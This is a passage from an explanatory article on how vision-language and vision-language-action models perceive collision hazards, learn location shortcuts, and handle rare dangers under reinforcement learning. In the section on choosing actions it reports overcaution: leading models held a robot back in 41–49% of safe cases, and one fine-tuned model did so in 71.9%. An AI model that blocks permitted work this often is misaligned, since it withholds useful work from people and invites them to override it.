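A humanoid would face the same problem, but its head cameras look down from well above the height of Spot's gripper. They may show more of the room, though a box in the robot's arms would still block part of the view. Because of these differences, the scores for Spot don't apply directly to a humanoid.

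### What an overhead map adds and removes

The researchers also replaced the camera images with a map of the room from above, on which lines and markers show where the robot and the person have been. A robot could draw such a map itself if it tracked its own position and the people around it. The map greatly reduced false alarms on near misses, but it made the models worse at recognising present contact:

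| Model | False alarms with two cameras | False alarms with the map | Macro-F1 on present contact with two cameras | Macro-F1 on present contact with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 34% | 51% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 28% | 47% | 39% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 34% | 6% | 50% | 24% |

Both effects come from what the map shows and what it leaves out. It shows whether two paths converge, which is hard to work out from a camera image when a nearby person fills half the frame. But it marks only the centre of each body, and whether a metre-long robot is touching a wall depends on a few centimetres and on which way the robot faces. A robot would probably need both the map and the camera image.

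Gemini Robotics-ER's 6% false-alarm rate is low partly because the model hardly ever warned about walls, even when it should have. With the map, its F1 for warnings about the surroundings was only 8.5%. False-alarm rates on this benchmark are noisy, and the researchers disregard differences below about 20 points, but all three drops in the table are larger than that.

### Blaming the person instead of the wall

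When the robot was about to hit a wall or furniture, 50.8% of the model's errors were predictions of a collision with the person. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gives more weight to a visible person than to the robot's actual path. In the stockroom, a model might keep warning about the crouching worker while the robot backs away from him into the shelving.

The harm from a wrong label depends on how the robot responds to the warning. If it stops for any predicted collision, the wrong label does no harm. If it steers away from whatever the model names, it may hit the shelf sooner, and the shelf can fall and injure the worker too.

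Other errors came from faulty reasoning about what the camera showed. In some clips, a wall filled the gripper camera's view, but the model dismissed it because the robot's body was further back, although the gripper is part of the body. In others, the model described the wall as extremely close but didn't classify this as contact without a visible dent or overlap, which these cameras can't be expected to show. The models did better in extreme cases, such as when a flat surface completely blocked the gripper camera.

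Changing the prompt doesn't seem to fix the problem. The researchers reworded GPT-5.5's prompt, shuffled the answer letters, and asked for a single letter without explanation. The largest gain was 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

### Other tests of danger

Staging accidents with a real robot would be unsafe, so three other groups used artificial scenes. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark built from hospital injury reports and robot safety rules. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of household robots doing something hazardous. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires models to recognise a danger and choose a response to it.

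Two studies used recordings from real mobile robots among people and obstacles. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give warnings in time. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) tested whether models can detect when a robot is too close to someone.

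| Test | What the model receives | What it has to answer | Who decided the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 generated images | Which injury is likely, how severe it is, when to step in, and which objects the robot may handle | Human raters, five for each written scenario and video |
| Pu and colleagues | 438 videos, some generated and some from a simulator | Whether the robot's action is unsafe, and from what moment | Two annotations per video, with 238 videos annotated again |
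| Cui and colleagues | 1,632 tasks with one or more generated frames | What the robot should do, and why | An AI model drafted the answers and five experts reviewed them |
| Farooq and colleagues | 34,912 frames from three real robots | Safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe | Thresholds applied to distance and contact sensors |
| Rudas and Kuzmenko | 1,243 images from a real robot's camera | One of four levels of danger | Annotators, by eye |

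The three benchmarks with artificial scenes cover varied hazards, but two of them exclude cases that would be hard for a robot. Jindal and colleagues dropped written scenarios and videos on which the raters disagreed too much. Cui and colleagues rejected frames in which something hid a key object or motion blurred it. These exclusions make sense because a benchmark needs a correct answer to score against. But they also mean that the scores on these two benchmarks come mostly from scenes whose danger was clear to people, and a worker half hidden behind cartons might have been excluded.

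### Judging distance in real recordings

To check whether their results depended on simulated images, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of a wheeled robot moving among people in a real indoor space. The recordings contain no collisions, so the model had to say whether the robot was within a metre of the person wearing the camera. It was right on 52% of 50 clips, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It also wrongly said the robot was within a metre in 10 of 12 clips where the robot came within 1.5 metres but no closer than one.

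GPT-5.5 applied the one-metre rule consistently, and its errors came from misjudging distance. It gave a distance estimate with each answer, and its verdict agreed with its own estimates in 49 of the 50 clips. But the estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with distances measured by a motion-capture system. In 6 of 20 frames where the robot was more than two metres away, the model estimated that it was within one metre.

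It did better at predicting an approach, getting 66% correct. The frames for that task were half a second apart instead of a tenth, so the robot in them visibly grew or moved. A robot that compares frames further apart may judge an approach better than one using a single view. With 50 clips, though, either score could be off by about 14 points.

Farooq and colleagues tested much smaller models, with seven to eight billion parameters, closer to what a robot can run on board. The best setting classified 73.4% of the frames correctly, but 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No setting recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419.

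That figure exaggerates the failure somewhat. The sensors' labels count a frame as unsafe when a person or obstacle is closer than 35 to 60 centimetres, depending on the robot, but the prompt described "unsafe" as contact, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision, without giving a distance. A model that called a person half a metre away "potentially unsafe" would have been marked wrong, even though that was a reasonable reading of the prompt. Farooq and colleagues also suspect that blur and blocked views make the last moments before contact hard to interpret.

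Readings of speed and distance helped in some settings. When the best-performing model, Qwen2.5-VL, received them along with the longest series of frames, its recall for potentially unsafe frames rose from 31% to 50%, but it still recognised hardly any unsafe frames.

Rudas and Kuzmenko asked models to make finer distinctions, on a scale from "no risk" to "a person is so close that the robot has to act at once". The three open models they tested, with about two to four billion parameters each, all scored slightly below random guessing on F1 (0.21–0.23 against 0.25). Before any further training, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 40% of the high-danger images, while the other two recognised less than 3%. With a more elaborate prompt and some training, Qwen2.5-VL reached 79%, but it raised so many false alarms that the researchers don't consider it ready for use. The annotators judged distance by eye, so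 some disagreement between neighbouring levels is to be expected.

Each model also drew a box around the person. The box's score was the area it shared with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes covered, so a perfect match scored 1. Qwen2.5-VL's boxes averaged 0.49 when it correctly recognised high danger and 0.46 when it missed the danger, so locating the person well made little difference to whether it recognised the risk. A model can give the right level of danger without basing it on the right person, but a robot that has to move away from that person needs to know where he is.

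### Warning in time

A warning is useful only if the robot can still act on it. Farooq and colleagues calculate the time a robot needs as

T = reaction time + v / a + safety margin

where v is its speed and a is how quickly it can slow down. For example, a robot moving at one metre per second that slows by one metre per second each second takes a second to stop. With half a second each for reaction and margin, it needs a warning two seconds ahead. The researchers count a warning as too early if it comes more than a further one to five seconds before that point. The formula suits wheeled robots. A humanoid may need longer, because it has to finish its step and keep its balance.

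Even with the widest allowance, the best setting gave a usable warning for only 19 of 86 unsafe events, or 22%. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11 and not at all for 7. Another setting warned before 84 of the 86 events, but it classified only 54% of all frames correctly, whereas always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. It probably caught so many events more because it raised alarms often than because it could predict danger. Since real danger is rare, a robot that stopped at every such alarm would usually be stopping unnecessarily.

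HomeSafe-Bench shows the same pattern. Pu and colleagues marked when each robot's action first visibly headed towards harm, when the harm became unavoidable, and when it happened. A model scores 100 points for naming a moment after the first visible sign and at least 0.2 seconds before the harm becomes unavoidable. It scores less for a later moment and nothing for one before the first sign.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Videos flagged as hazardous | Warnings too early, as a share of all videos | Warnings in the best window, as a share of all videos |
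|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 28.4 | 97% | 54% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 | 94% | 67% | 15% |

InternVL3.5-8B had the highest score, 97%. On its own, that score is weak evidence that the model can tell dangerous scenes from safe ones, because every video contains a hazard and a model that always raised the alarm would get 100%. Early warnings are the benchmark's closest equivalent to false alarms. The two commercial models date from 2025, so the table doesn't show what current ones can do.

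A robot would also have to wait for the answer. Pu and colleagues built a monitor in which a small model checks the scene continuously and passes unclear cases to a larger one. It scored 24.9 and took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, while a large model scored 19.4 and took 6.25 seconds. A robot walking at one metre per second covers more than three metres in 3.1 seconds, and Pu and colleagues note that hazards in a changing scene typically develop within one second.

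ASIMOV-2.0 reports better results on timing, but for a different question. Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and within half a second in 56% of the videos. This task is easier than watching an ordinary afternoon in which nothing may happen, because the model is told to find such a moment.

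The same benchmark suggests that the models' knowledge of danger is better than their ability to see it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. On videos based on the same kind of hospital report, accuracy fell by 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, and less for Gemini. A written scenario such as "a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth" states the important detail, which the model has to find for itself in a video.

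### Choosing what to do

Even when a robot recognises a danger, the right response depends partly on what its body can do. In the image part of ASIMOV-2.0, each model was given a limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Among the best models, the most common mistakes were about the shape and type of the gripper.

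Cui and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of decisions. Given an instruction and one image, a model has to choose whether the robot should proceed, proceed with stated precautions, refuse, or ask a question. With a series of images, it can also choose to recover from a mistake or hand over to a human. An answer counts as a complete decision only if the choice is right, the explanation identifies the actual risk, and the proposed next step would work. GPT-5 graded the explanations and next steps, and it agreed with human experts about 93% of the time in a check.

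Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% complete decisions on single images and 61.5% on series. GPT-6 Astra reached 55.8% and 57.2%. Both were far more likely to be too cautious than too bold. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 told the robot to go ahead in only 4.6% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question or a precaution, but it also held the robot back in 49.2% of the cases where proceeding was safe. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 6.5% and 41.7%. A home robot this cautious would be safe but tiresome, and its owner might start to override it.

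OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the TouchSafeBench test, and these results give a rough idea of how out of date its scores may be. The decisions of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in TouchSafeBench, were complete 48.5% of the time on Cui and colleagues' single images and 60.9% of the time on their series. GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher on single images and almost four points lower on series. Judging collisions is a different task, so newer models may have improved more on it, or less.

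Small models made the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-2B, which is about the size of the VLM in GR00T N1.7, told the robot to proceed in 46% of the single images and 75% of the series that called for something else. Cui and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter version on 40,000 examples. Its share of complete decisions rose from 37.3% to 52.2% on single images and from 13.1% to 27.4% on series. The training made the model safer partly by making it more reluctant to act. On the series, it no longer told the robot to proceed when it shouldn't, but it held the robot back in 71.9% of those where nothing was wrong, up from 47.4%.

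Good scores on single images don't always depend on seeing the hazard. Given only the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol still made complete decisions in 32.3% of cases, compared with 50.3% when it also had the image. An instruction to put a kettle next to a power strip, for example, already reveals most of the problem. On series of images, removing the pictures cut the model's score from 57.4% to 22.2%, which makes the series a better test of vision.

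The decision most relevant to ambiguity is whether to ask a question. In series where the robot lacked information it needed, GPT-6 Astra chose to ask 92% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 89%, but the open Qwen3.5-35B-A3B only 12%. The leading models can evidently recognise that an instruction is incomplete. It is less certain whether they would also ask about a brown shape behind some cartons, because Cui and colleagues removed the frames in which a key object was hidden.

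## Why do robots act wrongly on things they have seen correctly?

A robot that reads a scene correctly can still make the wrong movement. In simulation, VLAs often reach for the spot where an object stood during training, although the object is now in plain view somewhere else. In at least one widely used model, this error looks like a failure to see but has another cause.

### What demonstrations teach

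Engineers usually make a VLA by taking a VLM and training it further on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task while software records the camera images, the robot's joint positions, the instruction and the person's movements. Training then adjusts the policy until its movements match the recorded ones, a method called behaviour cloning. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a standard version of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

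loss = average of |a − π(p, I, l)|

Here a is the movement the person made, and π(p, I, l) is the movement the policy predicts from the robot's posture p, the images I and the instruction l.

Nothing in this formula depends on why a prediction was right. Suppose the soup stands at the back left of the table in every demonstration of "pick up the soup". The policy can learn to find the soup in the image, or it can learn that "soup" means back left, and the loss is equally low either way. The second rule is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but fails when the scene changes. Scene, instruction and target location nearly always go together in demonstrations, so shortcuts are plentiful. (Reinforcement learning can produce others, through the reward.)

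Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, put the problem in terms of information. If d is the decision the robot has to make, e the evidence that ought to settle it and s the shortcut, then the evidence adds this much for a policy that already has the shortcut:

I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − R

I(d; e) is how much information the evidence e gives about the decision d, and R is the part of that information that the shortcut also gives. If the soup is always at the back left, the two are equal, and looking for the soup adds nothing. The difference is also zero when the decision never varies. In successful demonstrations, the arm always lifts after the gripper closes, so nothing in them trains the policy to check whether it is holding anything.

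Training on more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't stop a robot from lifting its gripper after it has grasped nothing. When Liu and colleagues doubled their demonstrations from 500 to 1,000, a real robot's success at putting objects into containers rose from 42% to 48%, but it still lifted its gripper after 80% of empty grasps, compared with 82% before.

### Six models and a moved object

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs with one simulated arm on LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if it later dropped the object.

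In the first test, the requested object swapped places with another one on the table, and the instruction stayed the same. An arm that still reaches for the old place may be repeating the movement it learned for that table, whatever the instruction (a scene shortcut), or going to where the named object stood in training (an instruction shortcut). Both shortcuts lead to the same spot, so swapping the objects can't show which one the robot is using.

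Zhang and colleagues also kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. If the robot learned to pick up soup in that scene and now has to fetch butter, a scene shortcut will send it to the soup. An instruction shortcut will send it to where the butter stood in the scenes where it learned to fetch butter. A robot that looks for the butter will go to where the butter is now.

| Model | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: went to the scene's usual target | New request: went to the requested object's old place |
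|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 of 200 | 0 | 167 of 200 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 199 of 200 | 0 | 3 of 200 | 191 |
| π0 | 197 of 200 | 0 | 0 of 200 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 121 of 200 | 42 | 36 of 200 | 157 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly follow the scene. The three π models, from the company Physical Intelligence, respond to the instruction but use it to choose a memorized location. Only π0.5 ever reached the moved object, and even it closed its gripper on the right object only twice when the request changed.

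*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which supplied the altered scenes, reports more extreme cases. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the table, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a random string of letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

### Is the grounding unused or overridden?

The 42 successful reaches suggest that π0.5 can still find a named object in the image. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how much attention the tokens of the object's name give to each image patch. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, π0.5 averaged 6.4 times as much attention on the object as on an average patch, while four of the other models scored between 0.8 and 1.5 times. They didn't measure TurboVLA. PaliGemma,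 the VLM from which all three π models descend, also tracks moved objects. π0 and π0-FAST lost this ability during their general robot training, before their training on LIBERO.

Attention weights alone can't show whether the location of the bottle affects the arm. The model's grounding may be unused, meaning that the location has no effect on the arm. Or it may be overridden, meaning that the location does draw the arm towards the bottle but something else has a stronger effect.

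To find out, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network. The instruction can pass to the tokens that produce movement either directly or through the image tokens, which first take in the object's name from the instruction. The researchers closed one route by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, which left the images, the instruction and the other route in place.

| Route blocked | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 | Closed at the old place, out of 200 |
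|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

(The count starts at 29 instead of 42 because it leaves out two tasks in which the moved object stood where a different object had stood in training, so that a shortcut could have led there by luck.)

Blocking the route through the image cut correct reaches from 29 to zero, which shows that the robot used its grounding in those reaches but doesn't explain the misses. Blocking the direct route raised correct reaches to 64, which shows that some misses occurred because this route drew the arm away from an object the model had located. If merely disturbing the network had produced the extra reaches, they should have survived when the image route was also blocked, but nearly all of them disappeared. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with correct reaches falling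 from 35 to 0 when the image route was blocked and rising to 71 when the direct route was blocked.

In another test, the researchers blocked the image route and gave the movement tokens direct access to an instruction for a different object. All 50 reaches went to where that object had stood in training, compared with 30 when the tokens had no access to an instruction. The direct route evidently carries information about where objects stood in training.

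None of this shows up in unchanged scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked and in 213 of 250 with the image route blocked. Either route is usually enough when objects are in their usual places, so you can't tell from a high score on familiar scenes which one a robot relies on.

Neither block helped π0, which never reached the moved object. Its grounding seems to be lost, although its mistakes look just like those of π0.5. The separation isn't perfect in π0.5 either. The instruction tokens already contain information from the image, and image tokens can also carry remembered places, which may be why the arm still went to the old spot in 61 episodes with the direct route blocked.

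### A repair without retraining

If the model already has the right signal, it should be possible to amplify it. Like the action module in GR00T N1.7, π0.5 refines its movements from random noise. It takes ten steps, each of which follows a predicted velocity v. At every step, Zhang and colleagues also compute v with each route blocked. The difference from the normal v is that route's contribution, v_g for grounding through the image and v_d for the direct route. They then replace v with

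v + 5v_g − v_d

which removes the direct route's contribution and adds five times the grounding contribution to what v already contains.

In 500 episodes with moved objects, the share of first grasps on the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Correct reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, so the policy could evidently pick up milk in a new place all along. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

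The researchers had used some of the 500 episodes to choose the factor of five. A fairer estimate of the gain comes from the episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting position with those, where success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. The extra computation lengthens each query from about 0.16 to 0.25 seconds. The method also can't help when an object's name doesn't draw the model's attention to the right object. This was the case for "BBQ sauce", and the arm reached the swapped bottle in none of 50 episodes, with or without the repair. A version of π0.5 that other researchers had retrained to rely more on language did better, succeeding in 54.8% of the same 500 episodes.

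Strengthening the whole instruction can make the robot perform worse, because it strengthens both routes. With one existing method that does this, correct reaches for the soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the time the arm grasped the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

### The right object and the wrong action

Shortcuts can also tie an object to an action. Tsagkas and colleagues trained VLAs on a real tabletop arm with two skill-object pairs at a time and 16 demonstrations of each pair. In one case, the pairs were rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by five centimetres. They then swapped the instructions, so the robot had to rotate the banana.

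π0.5 earned 95.8% of the available points on the pairs it had practised, but only 38.2% on swapped pairs. OTTER, a smaller VLA, fell from 93.8% to 30.6%. A third of the points were for handling the right object, and both models usually did that. They then performed the action that had been paired with the object in training, so the banana moved back instead of turning. Each combination had only six attempts, but the gap was large in all four sets of tasks.

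Some confusion is unsurprising, because the demonstrations covered only two skill-object pairs and nothing in them showed that the skill was separate from the object. Tsagkas and colleagues built a VLA that receives the object's location and the skill's name through separate channels, and hid the detailed visual features from it in half of the training examples. It scored 91.7% on swapped pairs. But the design ties locations to positions in the camera image, so changing the camera's viewpoint in simulation cut its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%.

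### Changing what the demonstrations demand

Liu and colleagues kept the design of π0.5 and changed its training data in three ways. They inserted extra objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the most prominent object was no longer always the right one. They added details to the instructions that matter to the decision, such as which mug to use, where it stands and where to grip it. They also added segments of random movement and failed attempts, relabeled to describe what each one shows. For example, part of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl might serve as a valid example of moving an empty gripper to the left.

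They tested the result on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container, in 50 arrangements it hadn't seen. In separate trials, they placed a distracting object near the wrist camera or made the gripper close on nothing.

| Training | Task success | Took the distracting object | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
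| PerturBot | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, no wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 88% |

The samples are small. Each policy attempted each arrangement once, and the other two columns are each based on 50 trials per policy. The 95% intervals for task success are 42% ± 14 points and 84% ± 10 points. They don't overlap, so the improvement is very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

Removing the wrist camera made the robot best at resisting distraction, but only because it could no longer see the distracting object properly. When asked for that object, the robot without the camera selected it 48% of the time, compared with 90% for PerturBot. A robustness test that only adds distractions would therefore give a high score to a robot that ignores its camera.

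To catch this, Liu and colleagues propose a score that combines two measurements. R is how much the policy's movement changes when it shouldn't, for example after someone adds an irrelevant object. S is how much of the necessary change it makes when the target moves or the instruction names something else. The score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcut failures on the robot. For ordinary task success, the correlation was 0.31.

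PerturBot doesn't teach a robot to recover from its mistakes, because new labels can't add a movement that nobody recorded, such as reopening the gripper and trying again. The robot still lifted after about a quarter of its empty grasps.

### Reaching without images

If the position of a target is predictable enough, a policy may hardly need to look. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, withheld one kind of input at a time from a small simulated policy and measured its success on the four groups of LIBERO tasks:

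| Input withheld | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
| Image | 96.0% | 82.2% | 85.4% | 31.8% |
| Instruction | 97.2% | 82.0% | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| The robot's own posture | 18.2% | 33.8% | 44.0% | 2.0% |

The Object tasks change which object the robot must fetch but keep the layouts fixed, so Chen and colleagues think the policy can solve them from the robot's posture and the task's context. The Goal tasks all use the same scene, and the policy fails them without an instruction. Long tasks have several stages, and withholding the image hurts performance much more.

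The 96.0% result may not mean that the policy had no visual input. Chen and colleagues list removing the wrist camera as a separate condition, and they don't make clear whether that camera stayed on in the "no image" condition or whether they retrained the policy for that condition.

Other experiments found that VLAs depend heavily on vision. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), erasing the objects from only the wrist camera's view cut success to 2.7% for π0.5 and 0% for NVIDIA's GR00T, even though the other camera still showed the objects. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a policy without its image moved erratically and no longer distinguished between opposite instructions. *VLA-Trace* (2026) covered different parts of the picture with background, and covering the target object hurt performance most for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT.

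OpenVLA-OFT is also the model that closed its gripper at the object's old location in 100 out of 100 episodes. So a policy can depend on seeing an object without using the image to decide where to go. Zhang and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism in π0.5, where the movement tokens attend less to the object the further it is from the gripper. The instruction may therefore determine where the hand goes, and vision may refine the grasp once it arrives. This would explain why a robot that needs camera images can still close its gripper where there is no object.

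### Do these robots only match patterns?

Before most of these experiments, Marshall and Barron (2024) argued in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* that transformers give robots only "a facsimile of autonomy". In their view, a transformer maps inputs to outputs by interpolating and extrapolating from its training set, and becomes unreliable outside that set. It selects the movement with the highest predicted weight, and has no model of how the world works that could give a reason for that choice. They expected the resulting errors to be inescapable, and thought people would have to supervise the robots remotely or keep away from them.

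Marshall and Barron prefer designs based on animal brains. A honeybee navigates over several kilometres with fewer than a million neurons. They attribute this to specialised parts of its brain for tasks such as keeping track of direction. Both have an interest in this alternative, though that doesn't invalidate their argument. Marshall founded and holds shares in Opteran Technologies, which develops insect-inspired software for robots, and Barron is an unpaid member of its advisory board. Part of their case also rests on the failures of 2024's language models at mathematical reasoning, which later models have largely overcome.

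The tests with moved objects support their prediction about unfamiliar situations. Five of the six VLAs went to the object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes, so they were almost certainly replaying a pattern.

The results for π0.5 are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that the architecture causes the errors. Blocking one route more than doubled its correct reaches without any new training, so the network had already learned a better rule than the one it usually used. π0 and π0.5 are both transformers descended from the same VLM, but only π0.5 can still find a moved object by name. PerturBot also used a transformer, and it doubled a real robot's success by changing only the data.

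Marshall and Barron could correctly reply that finding a named object is itself a match between a word and a pattern of pixels, and that none of these experiments demonstrates reasoning or a model of the world. But if finding the object is also pattern matching, "only matching patterns" is a poor guide to what a robot will do. A robot that matches the word "milk" to the milk's present position will pick it up after someone moves it, while one that matches the word to a place on the table won't.

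### What this could mean in the stockroom

These experiments used robot arms reaching for objects, mostly in simulation, so we can only infer that their results apply to a walking humanoid. Suppose the stockroom robot learned its route from demonstrations in which the aisle was clear. The instruction "Take the box to the loading bay" would then always have been paired with the same straight walk. When a worker crouches in the aisle, the robot's VLM may identify him correctly, but the instruction may still trigger the learned walk.

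Zhang and colleagues measured where an arm goes when its target has been moved, and a robot may learn to avoid a person in its way differently from how it learns to find a carton of milk. But the argument about decisions that never vary applies at least as strongly to stopping for a person. If no demonstration includes it, the recordings contain no example of the right action, and recording more walks down an empty aisle won't add one.

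The fault might also be harder to locate in a humanoid. The VLM in the first Helix passes on scene and instruction together, so an engineer has no separate direct route to block, though the same shortcut could form inside the VLM. Asking the robot whether anyone is in the aisle wouldn't reveal the fault either, because it could answer correctly and keep walking. An engineer would have to put a dummy in the aisle, move it between runs, and check whether the robot's path changes with it.

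## What does reinforcement learning add to the problem?

With reinforcement learning, a robot can learn to stop for a worker even if no demonstration shows that behavior. But it learns only from situations that come up in training, and only what the reward measures. The stockroom may present situations that didn't come up in training, and what matters there may include things the reward didn't measure.

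Engineers use reinforcement learning mainly to train whole-body controllers in simulation. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says such a controller handles "the body coordination, collision avoidance, balance, all that stuff". Many research controllers, unlike the one in Helix 02, take in depth images or a height map of the ground, so a misread scene can affect the legs directly. Engineers also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune VLAs and other camera-based policies that have already learned from demonstrations.

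### States, observations and beliefs

At each step of training, the policy receives a reward, a number that might be positive for walking at the requested speed and negative for falling. The return is the total over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Training changes the policy to raise its average return.

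*VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes humanoid walking as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state is everything that is true of the robot and its surroundings, including the legs behind the cartons. The observation is the incomplete, noisy information about the state that the sensors provide. The reward depends on the state, but the policy has to choose an action based on the observation.

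Suppose one state has only cartons in the aisle, another has a man among them, and both produce the same image. A policy that reacts only to the current image must treat them alike. It could stop some of the time, but it would stop equally often in both states. More training can't change this, because it can at most find the action with the highest average return over all the states that produce that image.

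Something similar may have happened in *ViLoMan* (2026), where a Unitree G1 humanoid closes doors using depth images. In one failure, the robot pushed the door but stopped while the door was still open by slightly more than the permitted 10 degrees. It probably stopped early because the depth image loses contrast as the door nears its frame, which makes an almost closed door look like a closed one.

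Memory can separate states that look alike now but looked different earlier. A belief is the probability of each possible state, given everything the robot has observed and done so far. A new image changes it by Bayes' rule:

new odds of a person = old odds × (chance of this image with a person / chance of this image without one)

If the image is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The robot then has to rely on earlier information, such as a brief view of a sleeve from the other end of the aisle. Learned controllers usually don't calculate a belief explicitly. They receive several past frames, or carry a memory from one step to the next, and training determines what that memory keeps.

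### When is it worth walking on?

Suppose that walking on earns 1 if the path is clear and costs 100 if a person is there, while stopping earns 0. If p is the probability of a person, walking on earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

This is positive only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. Being 98% sure that the brown shape is all carton isn't enough.

A robot that estimates a 0.5% chance that a person is present calculates an expected reward of 0.495 for walking on, so it does. If the true chance is 5%, walking on earns an average reward of −4.05. The opposite mistake loses less reward. A robot that assumes 5% when the true chance is 0.5% stops and gives up an expected 0.495. If the robot can't tell which estimate is right and gives them equal weight, the chance averages 2.75% and it should stop.

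A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns these chances from how often things happen in training. If a person is hidden behind 0.5% of the simulated stacks, the policy with the best return will keep walking, which is the right decision in the simulator. That decision is wrong in a warehouse where the figure is 5%, even though training rewarded it.

### Why training neglects rare hazards

A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 episodes and carries a penalty of 100 lowers the average return by 100/100,000, or 0.001. If returns otherwise vary by about 1 from one episode to the next, reducing the random error in the average to 0.001 takes a million episodes. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the hazard has a 90% chance of never occurring.

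The details of a training method can make this worse. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a G1 policy that walks up to an object and grasps it. Each update uses 32 starting situations, with eight attempts at each. If one starting situation in 100,000 contained a hidden person, about one update in 3,000 would include such a situation. The method also learns only from differences between the eight attempts, and discards any group in which all succeed or all fail. If the robot failed all eight attempts by walking into the person, it would learn nothing from them.

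Raising the penalty to 10,000 would increase its effect on the average to 0.1. But walking on would then have a higher expected reward than stopping only if the chance of a person were below about 0.01%, so the robot would stop for almost anything. Engineers can instead make the hazard more common in simulation, but unless they reweight those episodes, the policy will learn to act as if people were behind stacks more often than they are.

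Walking controllers often train without moving people. Ren and colleagues explain that moving obstacles take a lot of computation to simulate. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) trained a G1 to run and walk over rough ground. It lists among its limitations that the tests covered only static scenes, with one forward-facing camera and ten trials for each combination of terrain and gait.

### Simulated and real sensors

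Even a hazard that is common in simulation may look different through a real sensor. A simulator that measures the distance to solid shapes treats a glass door as a wall unless someone programs it otherwise. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that real laser light can pass through the glass and leave the door off the robot's map. Depth cameras have similar trouble. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a glass surface that a robot might mistake for open space because of faulty depth readings.

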